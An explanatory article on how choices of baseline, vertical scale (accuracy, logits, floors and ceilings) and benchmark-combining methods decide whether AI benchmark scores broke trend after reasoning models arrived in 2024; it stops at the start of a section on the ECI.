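# Choosing baselines and scales when judging whether AI benchmark trends broke

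## What it means for a benchmark trend to break

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Developers and outside researchers run each new AI model on it, and the scores, plotted by date, give a rough history of what models could do. A benchmark trend breaks when new scores depart from the path of earlier ones by more than chance would explain. Whether that happened in late 2024 is still disputed. OpenAI released the first widely available reasoning model in September 2024, and scores on mathematics, coding and science tests rose fast over the following months.

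ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called o3's result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy, and o3 scored 75.7%. Joel Becker, however, says in *Straight lines on graphs* that AI progress is "remarkably regular over time". Becker works at METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, and METR's own trend seems to bend upward around 2024. He doubts that new training methods explain most of the bend, and argues that about 20 effective data points are too few to reliably distinguish a break from a noisy continuation.

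These two readings are based on different tests, so both could be right. But part of the disagreement is about how to define a break.

### Scores and saturation

A score is usually the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. It depends on the testing procedure as well as the model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 models, gives three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, and scored 83% using the consensus of 64 attempts and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 attempts. For the older GPT-4o, the post gives 12% in its text and 9.3% in its appendix. An analyst who mixes such figures can make a jump between models look larger or smaller, even though the models have not changed.

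A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI gave this as its reason for turning from two older mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, to AIME. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R. They then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation.

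That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On a 900-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, their default gives an index of 0.80, or high saturation, while counting all 900 questions gives about 0.001, or very low. They report that only 18.3% of benchmarks stay in the same saturation band when they change this setting, though the ranking of benchmarks shifts little (a correlation of 0.92).

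Saturation also distorts the shape of a time series. Suppose that a model's odds of answering correctly grow ninefold every year. Its scores might then run 1.2%, 10%, 50%, 90%, 98.8%, for yearly gains of about 9, 40, 40 and 9 points. Progress in the odds is perfectly steady, yet a reader of the raw percentages would see a burst and then a stall. (The logit, a scale built from those odds, straightens this particular curve.)

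Scores near the bottom of the range cause a similar problem. Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" for the case where the leading models cluster well below the ceiling, and note that such a test may separate models again after a change such as the arrival of reasoning models. Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-1. Scores stayed near zero for years, and the post that announced o3's result already described the test as "saturating". Any progress below the level of ability the test could measure barely affected its scores.

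Most analysts also discard models that did not set a new record when released. The remaining models, in order of release date, form the frontier series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) follows this rule by default. A model can belong to the series for one test but not for another. In OpenAI's table, GPT-4o scores 88.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, o1-preview scores 92.3% and o1 scores 90.8%, so o1 is excluded because it falls below o1-preview. The same three models score 9.3%, 44.6% and 74.4% on AIME, where o1 does qualify.

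### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of working before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and published scores for the full o1 the same day, but it didn't release the full model until December. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI showed o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize later said that the released version was not the one it had tested. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to date the score from ARC Prize's test to December, date it to April, or leave it out of any series of released models.

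The clearest public account of the training is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program marks them, by checking a mathematical result or running code against test cases. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i sets how strongly training favours or discourages that answer. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, A_i is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. No step in this procedure shows the model how to reason, yet its chains of reasoning grew longer during training.

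R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during one training run. So a fivefold rise can come from adding a single stage of training to an existing language model, which makes a sudden break plausible, at least on tests of this kind. The result is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the method needs answers that a program can grade. DeepSeek found R1-Zero limited at writing and open-domain question answering, and OpenAI reported that human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

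### Four shapes the trend could have

A hypothetical capability index, measured once a year in arbitrary units, is 100 in year 1 and 110 in year 2. Reasoning models arrive just after the second measurement.

| Hypothesis | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken line | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Level jump, then the old slope | 100 | 110 | 135 | 145 |
| Lasting slope change | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 |
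| Smooth acceleration | 100 | 110 | 124 | 142 |

If the trend is unbroken, reasoning models are how the field kept gaining its usual 10 units a year. A level jump is a one-time rise above the old line, here of 15 units, after which progress resumes at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, here from 10 to 20 units a year starting at year 2. Under smooth acceleration, the yearly gain keeps growing (10, 14, 18), and no single date marks a break. These changes can also be combined. A jump of 15 units together with a doubled slope would give 100, 110, 145, 165.

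Three readings are not enough to distinguish a jump from a new slope. A rise from 110 to 135 could be a jump of 15 on top of the usual 10, or the first year of a trend that now gains 25 a year. Only the fourth reading would show which, since it would be 145 after a jump and 160 on the new slope. A slope change is even harder to distinguish from smooth acceleration. If both rows continue by the same rules, they differ by at most 8 units through year 6, when both reach 190, so noise of a few units would hide the difference for years.

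### Measuring a jump in years

Units like these mean little outside their own test. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden advances in the history of technology, converts them into time. Its measure, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is the number of years by which an advance came early:

$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

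The y terms are the new and previous values of the metric, the t terms are their dates, and r is the average yearly progress over the earlier trend. In AI Impacts' example, a metric that has grown by 2 units a year and last stood at 600 reaches 800 five years later. The 200 units amount to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so subtracting the 5 years that passed gives a D of 95 years. AI Impacts counts ten years or more as a substantial discontinuity and a hundred or more as a large one. It separately calls a discontinuity "robust" when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

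In the table above, D at year 3 is 1.5 years for the level jump, 1 year for the slope change, 0.4 years for smooth acceleration and 0 for the unbroken line. All are far below the ten-year threshold. That threshold suits bridges and ships, which have centuries of records, better than benchmarks, which may last only a few years, so for AI the value of D is more useful than the label.

ARC-AGI-1 gives a much larger number. Scores rose five points in four years, or 1.25 points a year, so o3's gain of 70.7 points over GPT-4o equals almost 57 years of progress, or about 56 after subtracting the months between the two models. This figure is unreliable because the rate comes from a period when scores were near the test's floor, and dividing by such a small rate makes any gain look very large. The calculation also skips o1, which scored well above GPT-4o and well below o3, so a series that includes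 it splits the rise into two smaller steps.

The apparent size of a break also depends on the scale. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate in an image-labelling contest to 16.4%, when no other team had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts that improvement at 3 years of progress when measured by the raw error rate, 4 by its logarithm and 6 by its reciprocal.

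### Why a steeper slope need not be a discontinuity

Suppose the rate of progress rises from r to k times r and stays there, with no jump. If new records arrive Δ years apart, each one represents kΔ years of progress at the old rate, so

$$D = (k - 1)\,\Delta$$

With a doubled slope and a new record every three months, each record comes a quarter of a year early. For a record to come ten years early at that slope, records would have to be ten years apart. By contrast, a level jump of J units adds J/r years at a single point, however often new records arrive. AI Impacts also revises r as it goes, and after two surprising points in a row it generally adopts the faster rate as the new trend. A lasting slope change then stops registering, even though the distance from the old line keeps growing.

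AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that land speed records went from gaining 1.8 mph a year to gaining 164 mph a year at about the time the first jet-propelled car appeared. No record came ten years early when measured against a single line through all the records, but four did when measured against several separate lines. Flight airspeed records both jumped and began growing faster, with a 1956 record that came 19 years early and average growth that rose from 16 to 129 mph a year.

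The difference matters to people who dispute whether AI progress will be gradual. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts the best-known version of that dispute. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects world output to double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expects something far more abrupt. Christiano uses "gradual" to mean that the intermediate stages happen, even if they happen quickly, and a four-year doubling would itself be extraordinarily fast. A doubled slope on a benchmark is therefore compatible with gradual progress in his sense.

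The difference between a jump and a steeper slope also matters for safety planning. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a jump could carry capabilities past existing safety measures and governance. It also predicts that researchers will use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, which is easier when successive generations are close in capability, even if they arrive quickly. A steeper slope keeps them close but leaves society less time to respond, which the essay treats as a separate problem.

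A jump on a benchmark chart may reflect progress that was steep but continuous. The essay *Continuity Assumptions* points out that a true step and a very steep but continuous rise look alike at low resolution. Charts that plot scores by release date have low resolution because they show only the models that companies chose to release. OpenAI, for example, reported that o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with more computation, both in training and while answering, but the public saw only the released models. A jump in level worth a year or two of progress, if there was one in 2024, would also be small compared with the discontinuities that Yudkowsky and Christiano argue about.

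### The choices an analyst makes

An analyst makes several choices when deciding which shape fits the scores of 2024 and 2025. The first is the vertical scale, which matters because AlexNet's jump was twice as large on one scale as on another. The second is whether to read each test separately or combine many into an index, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which can remain useful after any one test saturates. The third is the baseline, the years and models used to estimate r, which every figure in years depends on. The fourth is whether the horizontal axis shows release date or the computation that went into each model, since a rise that looks abrupt by date may look ordinary by computation.

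It makes sense to fit curves and test for a break only after making these choices. Epoch AI ran such a test and found acceleration on three of four measures. A good fit doesn't rule out Becker's suspicion that the tests have drifted towards the kind of task developers train their models on. If they have, part of the break would come from the change in the tests. An analyst can then test the same scores under different combinations of choices to see which conclusions hold, and compare the remaining curves' forecasts with the scores of models released later.

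## Choosing the vertical scale for a single test

Suppose the best score on a test is 50% one year, 70% the next and 90% the year after. In percentage points, progress was steady at 20 a year. But the best model's error rate fell from 50% to 30% and then to 10%, a drop of two-fifths in the first year and two-thirds in the second. Someone who cares about errors could reasonably say that progress sped up. Both descriptions are correct, and choosing between them means choosing a vertical scale.

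### Accuracy, error, odds and logits

Let p be accuracy, the fraction of questions answered correctly, so that the error rate is 1 − p. On a linear scale, the two give the same information, because the error chart is the accuracy chart turned upside down. They differ on a log scale, where equal ratios appear as equal steps. A rise in accuracy from 1% to 2% then looks as large as one from 50% to 100%, while if error is plotted instead, a drop from 20% to 10% looks as large as one from 2% to 1%.

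The odds, p/(1 − p), are the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 50% has odds of 1, and a score of 90% has odds of 9. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln p - \ln(1-p)$$

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p) − ln(1 − p). Near 0% the second term is almost zero, so the logit behaves like the log of accuracy. Near 100% the first term is almost zero, so the logit behaves like the log of the error rate with the sign reversed. The scale is symmetric around 50%, with 90% at about +2.2 and 10% at about −2.2.

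| Scale | 50% | 70% | 90% | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Log of accuracy | −0.69 | −0.36 | −0.11 | 0.7 |
| Log of error rate, sign reversed | 0.69 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 2.2 |
| Odds | 1.0 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Logit | 0 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 1.6 |

The same three scores therefore show a slowdown, steady progress or a fivefold acceleration, depending on the scale. For any three rising scores, some order-preserving scale makes the two gains equal. The scores alone can't show whether progress accelerated, so an analyst needs a separate reason for choosing a scale.

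### Why a straight line in logits is an S-curve in accuracy

Suppose that the logit rises by a constant amount b each year, so that it equals a + bt at time t. Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

This is the logistic curve, the most common of the S-shaped curves that people call sigmoids. Its steepness at any moment is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = b\,p(1-p)$$

If b is 1 logit a year, accuracy rises at 25 points a year when it passes 50%, 9 points a year at 90% and 1 point a year at 99%. A chart of raw accuracy therefore curves upward until 50% and downward after it, even though b is constant. On the logit scale, the slope changes only if b changes.

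One reason to expect an S-curve is the way difficulty varies among the questions. If a model answers every question easier than its own capability and fails every harder one, its accuracy is the share of questions below that level. When most questions are of middling difficulty, a steadily improving model's accuracy rises slowly through the few easy questions, quickly through the middling ones, and slowly again through the few hardest. When difficulty is spread evenly, accuracy rises in a straight line to 100%. When the test consists of one easy batch and one very hard batch, accuracy stalls between them and then rises again, so the trend isn't straight in either raw accuracy or logits. The right scale therefore depends partly on how the test's makers chose their questions, which an outside analyst often can't see.

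### Floors and ceilings

The plain logit assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing earns 25% on average. A test with wrong answers in its key also has a maximum below 100%, because a model that is always right still loses those marks. Call the guessing floor g and the ceiling c. The adjusted scale measures how far a score has come between them:

$$\text{logit}\!\left(\frac{p-g}{c-g}\right) = \ln\frac{p-g}{c-p}$$

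| Assumption | 50% | 70% | 90% | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor or ceiling | 0 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 1.6 |
| Floor of 25% | −0.69 | 0.41 | 1.87 | 1.3 |
| Ceiling of 95% | 0.11 | 1.03 | 2.89 | 2.0 |
| Both | −0.59 | 0.59 | 2.56 | 1.7 |

The floor makes the first gain larger, because a score of 50% on such a test is only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The ceiling mostly enlarges the second gain, because going from 70% to 90% cuts the distance to 100% by a factor of three but the distance to a 95% ceiling by a factor of five.

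Real ceilings can be far lower than 95%. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate of its first version at 43% across the three main tiers, which leaves a maximum score of 57%. A rise from 40% to 50% on that version is 0.41 logits with an assumed ceiling of 100%, but 1.11 logits with a ceiling of 57%. Epoch released a second version in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 deleted problems in those tiers. Before the audit that found these errors, an analyst who saw scores flatten in the fifties could easily have attributed this to the models rather than to faulty problems.

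Both adjustments can also fail because the formula has no value for a score outside the assumed range. Epoch AI found three older models scoring between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test where guessing would average 25%, because they didn't put their answers in the required format. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* would exceed an assumed ceiling of 95%. A model may score above the ceiling because it makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the answer key, or because the ceiling is too low.

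Scores of exactly 0% or 100% cause trouble even without an adjustment, because their logits are infinite. A common fix is to replace them with slightly less extreme values. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI clips scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting its index. Clipping is harmless in a model that allows for noise and uses many tests, but on a chart of a single test, the replacement value can determine the result.

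On ARC-AGI-1, o3's gain in raw points equals almost 57 years of progress at the earlier rate. To repeat the calculation in logits, the analyst has to replace the 0% that began the earlier series, because 0% has no finite logit. If the replacement is 0.1%, the four-year climb to 5% is 3.96 logits and o3's rise from 5% to 75.7% is 4.08, or about four years of progress. If the replacement is 1%, the early climb is only 1.65 logits and o3's gain equals about ten years. Using logits removes most of the 57 years, but how much remains depends on the replacement value, and the difference between 0.1% and 1% would be hard to see on a chart of percentages.

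### Sampling error near the top

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from a much larger pool. If n questions are independent and each answer is right or wrong, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). To convert it to logits, multiply by the slope of the logit function, which is 1/(p(1 − p)):

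$$\text{SE}(\text{logit}) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. For a test of that size, the standard errors are as follows.

| Score | In percentage points | In logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.33 |

As a score approaches 100%, its sampling error shrinks in percentage points but grows in logits. Adjusting the logit scale for a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95% nearly doubles the error at a score of 90%, to 0.46 logits.

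In the series of 50%, 70% and 90%, the second gain in plain logits is larger than the first by 0.50. If each model had answered its own set of 198 questions, that difference would have a standard error of about 0.42, so chance could easily produce it. But models normally answer the same questions, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which cancels much of the luck in the choice of questions. In the most favourable case, where each stronger model also answers everything the weaker ones got right, the standard error falls to 0.25, and the apparent acceleration is two standard errors from zero. Even then, a second gain 1.6 times the first is borderline evidence of acceleration on a test of this size.

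These formulas are also approximations, and they become less accurate near 0% and 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that the usual error bar has zero width when a model gets every question right, even though uncertainty remains. (The logit version becomes infinite, which doesn't help either.) In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the intervals did worse on shorter tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. For a perfect score on the 15 questions of AIME, the Wilson interval runs from about 80% to 100%. For a score of 95% on 198 questions, it runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. That is 1.26 logits wide, almost as wide as the gain from 70% to 90%.

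Repeated attempts at each question reduce the variance of a score only up to a point. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, four attempts per question halve the variance, but unlimited attempts remove only two-thirds of it. The rest comes from the choice of questions. Related questions also make a score less precise, because they carry less information than independent ones. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large.

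### Sigmoids fitted too early

Analysts also use the S-curve to forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) models scores as a sigmoid of either release date or training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a sigmoid to models' pass rate during reinforcement learning, plotted against the logarithm of compute. It reports that the sigmoid gave a more stable fit than a power law, the usual choice for earlier stages of training. The curve's parameters include the level at which performance flattens and the amount of compute that brings half of the total gain.

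These are hard to estimate before the curve has reached its midpoint. Take a sigmoid with ceiling c, growth rate b and midpoint t₀. Well before the midpoint it is almost a pure exponential:

$$\frac{c}{1+e^{-b(t-t_0)}} \approx \left(c\,e^{bt_0 \cdot (-1)}\right)e^{bt}$$

We can estimate b and the quantity in brackets from early scores, but many pairs of c and t₀ give the same quantity, so we can't tell a low ceiling reached soon from a high ceiling reached later. The two curves below both start at 1%, and p/(c − p) triples every year in both.

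| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 21% | 45% | 71% | 88% |
| Ceiling of 40% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.5% | 16% | 27% | 34% | 38% |

Through year 2 they differ by less than a point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.9 points for a score of 8% on 198 questions. By year 6 they are 50 points apart. Fixing the ceiling at 100% makes the fit more stable, but only because the analyst has assumed the ceiling instead of estimating it from the data.

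David Owen made the same point in a 2024 study of how predictable benchmark scores are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites Owen for the finding that scores follow a roughly sigmoid path against both computation and time, and for the warning that forecasts are especially hard before the steep part begins. An analyst looking for a break could therefore raise a false alarm. If a curve fitted to the first three scores had the 40% ceiling, a later score of 71% would look like a large departure from trend, even though the early scores were compatible with it.

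### Jumps that come from the marking rule

The rule that marks the answers can bend a trend before the analyst has chosen any scale. In 2022 and 2023 many researchers reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the marking produced most of these jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many tests give a mark only if every token in the answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability

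$$\text{accuracy} \approx q^{L}$$

Suppose that accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, and that answers are five tokens long. If an answer counts as correct only when every token is correct, accuracy on whole answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so the second gain is three times the first. Converting the whole-answer scores to logits reduces that ratio to about 1.1, close to the per-token ratio of 1, but the same conversion gives 1.4 for two-token answers and 0.9 for ten-token answers. No standard transformation undoes the effect of this marking rule for answers of every length.

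Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required an exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped at the largest model sizes. When they instead counted how many tokens would need changing to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored slightly above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

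Later work supports part of this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Instead of marking answers right or wrong, it measured the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities. Performance still began to improve only after pre-training loss, the model's error in predicting text, had fallen below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps and leave others. A jump under all-or-nothing marking is therefore a reason to check another metric, though the jump may well appear there too.

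These studies plot performance against model size or training loss, so they provide little direct evidence about when performance changed, but the mechanism plausibly matters for reasoning models. Only the final answer counts on AIME, and a long solution can fail at any step. If a problem took 20 independent steps, raising the reliability of each from 95% to 99% would raise the score from 36% to 82%. Actual steps aren't independent, and reasoning models sometimes catch their own mistakes, but a modest gain in reliability could still produce a large gain in the score. Anyone who needs the whole answer gets the full benefit of that larger gain, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying skill changed abruptly.

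### Whether the scores can choose the scale

The data don't settle which scale to use. Ho and colleagues ran the most direct test, on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, and tried two link functions between capability and score: a logistic curve and a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. Between those limits, the straight line treats equal gains in raw accuracy as equal gains in capability. In cross-validation on held-out scores, the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the clipped line 86.8%.

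That difference is too small to favour either. AIC, a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, slightly favoured the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues judged the two about equally good. Yet on a test with no guessing floor, the scores of 50%, 70% and 90% imply steady progress under the clipped line and a 1.6-fold acceleration under the logistic curve.

Linear and logit scales fit equally well because the logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle. Measured from 50%, a score of 80% is 1.39 logits up, and a straight line with the same slope at 50% gives 1.20. At 95%, the figures are 2.94 and 1.80. The scales differ mainly at the extremes, where single scores are least informative in logits and faulty questions distort results the most. Better data there could in principle decide between them. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good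 y-axis* gives the example of chess ratings, which moved from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve implied. Chess has many games between mismatched players, but AI benchmarks have no comparable record.

Fitting each test separately doesn't help much. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S that approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves its floor) to the record scores on each of five benchmarks. By AIC, the logistic curve fit best on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the straight line on GSM8K and MATH, and the Gompertz curve on HumanEval, a coding test. Most of the margins over the runner-up were about one AIC point or less, which is weak evidence, and each fit rested on only 7 to 10 scores. The fitted ceiling was 104% for HumanEval, which no model can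 reach, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, which later models have passed.

The choice of scale can also change which test seems to have moved most. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, OpenAI reported a rise from 9.3% to 44.6% on AIME and from 88.0% to 92.3% on MMLU. The AIME gain is about eight times as large in raw points and about four times as large in logits, but only 1.6 times as large in logits if MMLU has the 94% ceiling that Krakauer fitted. That last ratio deserves little weight because the ceiling was estimated from seven data points. Even so, the raw scores clearly exaggerate how far o1-preview's gains were confined to mathematics, because GPT-4o's MMLU score left so little room for improvement.

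### What speaks for each scale

Raw accuracy suits questions about the tasks themselves. If a company wants to know what share of its software bugs a model can fix, a rise from 50% to 70% means as many additional bugs fixed as a rise from 70% to 90%. Raw accuracy is also the easiest scale to check, and it needs no estimate of a ceiling. It works tolerably for trends while scores stay in the middle of the range.

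The logarithm of the error rate is more useful where failures have serious consequences. A system that fails once in 100 attempts differs greatly in practice from one that fails once in 1,000, yet their accuracy differs by less than a percentage point. Early progress barely shows on this scale, since going from 1% to 10% correct cuts errors by only about a tenth. Near 100% accuracy, the measured errors may come from mistakes in the answer key.

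Logits are usually the better starting point for judging whether a trend broke, because they don't force a slowdown as scores approach 100%. They are preferable partly for convenience, given how well the clipped line did. The scale should include the guessing floor whenever the test's format fixes it. It is safer to base a ceiling on an audit of the questions than to infer it from where scores have flattened, since the flattening may be what is in dispute.

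A verdict is suspect if a small change in the assumed ceiling changes it. With scores of 50%, 70% and 90% and no floor, the second gain is 1.7 times the first with a ceiling of 98%, 2.0 times with a ceiling of 95%, and 3.3 times with a ceiling of 91%. The acceleration in the last case comes mostly from assuming that the newest model has almost nothing left to gain. A verdict is equally suspect if it depends on how the analyst replaced a score of zero, or if the fitted ceiling is above 100% or below a score that a model has already achieved. A long flat stretch in the middle of the range suggests that the test combines a batch of easy questions with a batch of hard ones, and would be better split in two.

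One simple check is to drop every score below 10% or above 90% and see whether the break remains. Epoch AI uses the same range for a different purpose: it includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's adjusted scores fall within that range. On an old test, the check can remove most of the recent scores. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA Diamond comes, as now "clearly saturated".

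## Combining many tests into one index

Most of the tests that could separate the models of 2023 have saturated, and those models would have scored near zero on many of the tests that separate today's. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Tracking a trend from well before the first reasoning models to well after them therefore requires combining several tests.

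Tests can be combined into one index when some models have taken more than one of them. If some models took both an old test and a newer one, their scores show how much harder the newer one is. That makes it possible to compare a model that took only the old test with one that took only the newer test. Examiners compare students who sat different exams using a set of statistical methods called item response theory, which Epoch AI has adapted for its index.

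### One equation for every score

Ho and colleagues assume that a single equation gives the score of any AI model m on any benchmark b:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. Epoch AI compares them to chess ratings, which both players and puzzles can have. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope α, also called discrimination, sets how fast scores rise around that point. A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

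Taking the logit of both sides gives α(C − D), so on any one test the index is the logit scale with a different zero and unit. It has the same weaknesses near floors and ceilings. The equation doesn't include dates or training compute, so an assumption about either can't create a bend in the resulting trend. However, it relies on the assumption that one number describes each model.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to their 1,324 scores, leaving out models with three scores or fewer. A full grid of 179 models and 38 benchmarks would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it is empty. The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusts them all together to make this sum as small as possible:

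$$\sum_{(m,b)} \Big(s_{m,b} - \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here s is the actual score, θ stands for all the parameters, and λ is 0.1. The first part is ordinary least squares. The second, L2 regularization, penalises extreme parameter values. Without it, a benchmark on which every model scored 0% would have no finite difficulty, because a higher difficulty would always fit slightly better. Even with the penalty, Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

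The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, and doubling them all while halving every slope doesn't change the product of slope and difference. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 by hand. A model at 2 isn't twice as capable as a model at 1, because a different zero would change that ratio. But if the frontier gains 0.3 units one year and 0.6 the next, the yearly gain has doubled under any choice of zero and unit, and a search for a break needs only that kind of comparison.

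### Stitching two tests by hand

In the smallest useful example, an early model takes only an old test, a late model takes only a new one, and a middle model takes both. We give both tests a slope of 1 and set the old test's difficulty to 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 2.20 |
| Late | – | 50% | 4.39 |

The early model scores 50% on the old test, so both are at 0. The middle model's 90% on that test has a logit of 2.20, which is its capability. Its 10% on the new test has a logit of −2.20, so the new test is 2.20 units above the middle model, at 4.39 after rounding. The late model is also at 4.39 because it scores 50% on the new test. The equation predicts that it would score 98.8% on the old test, which it never took. Capability rose by 2.20 from each model to the next, so progress was steady.

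That verdict depends on the slope that we gave the new test:

| Slope of the new test | Its difficulty | Gain, early to middle | Gain, middle to late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.59 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 3.30 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

All three rows fit the four scores perfectly, but the pace of progress doubles in the first, holds steady in the second and halves in the third. Scores from a second model that took both tests could show which row is right. If that model scored 70% on the old test, its predicted score on the new one would be 5.4% under the first row, 2.8% under the second and 0.7% under the third. On a 100-question test, those are about five, three and one correct answers, so a few hard questions could determine whether progress seems to have sped up.

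An error in the middle model's score also affects the late model's estimated capability. If the middle model had scored 95% on the old test and still 10% on the new one, both models' estimated capabilities would rise by 0.75, even with no change in the late model's answers. Ho and colleagues have far more links between tests, which averages out much of the noise. But where a new generation of tests replaces an old one, many of the links still pair a score near the top of the old test with one near the bottom of the new.

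### From raw units to the ECI

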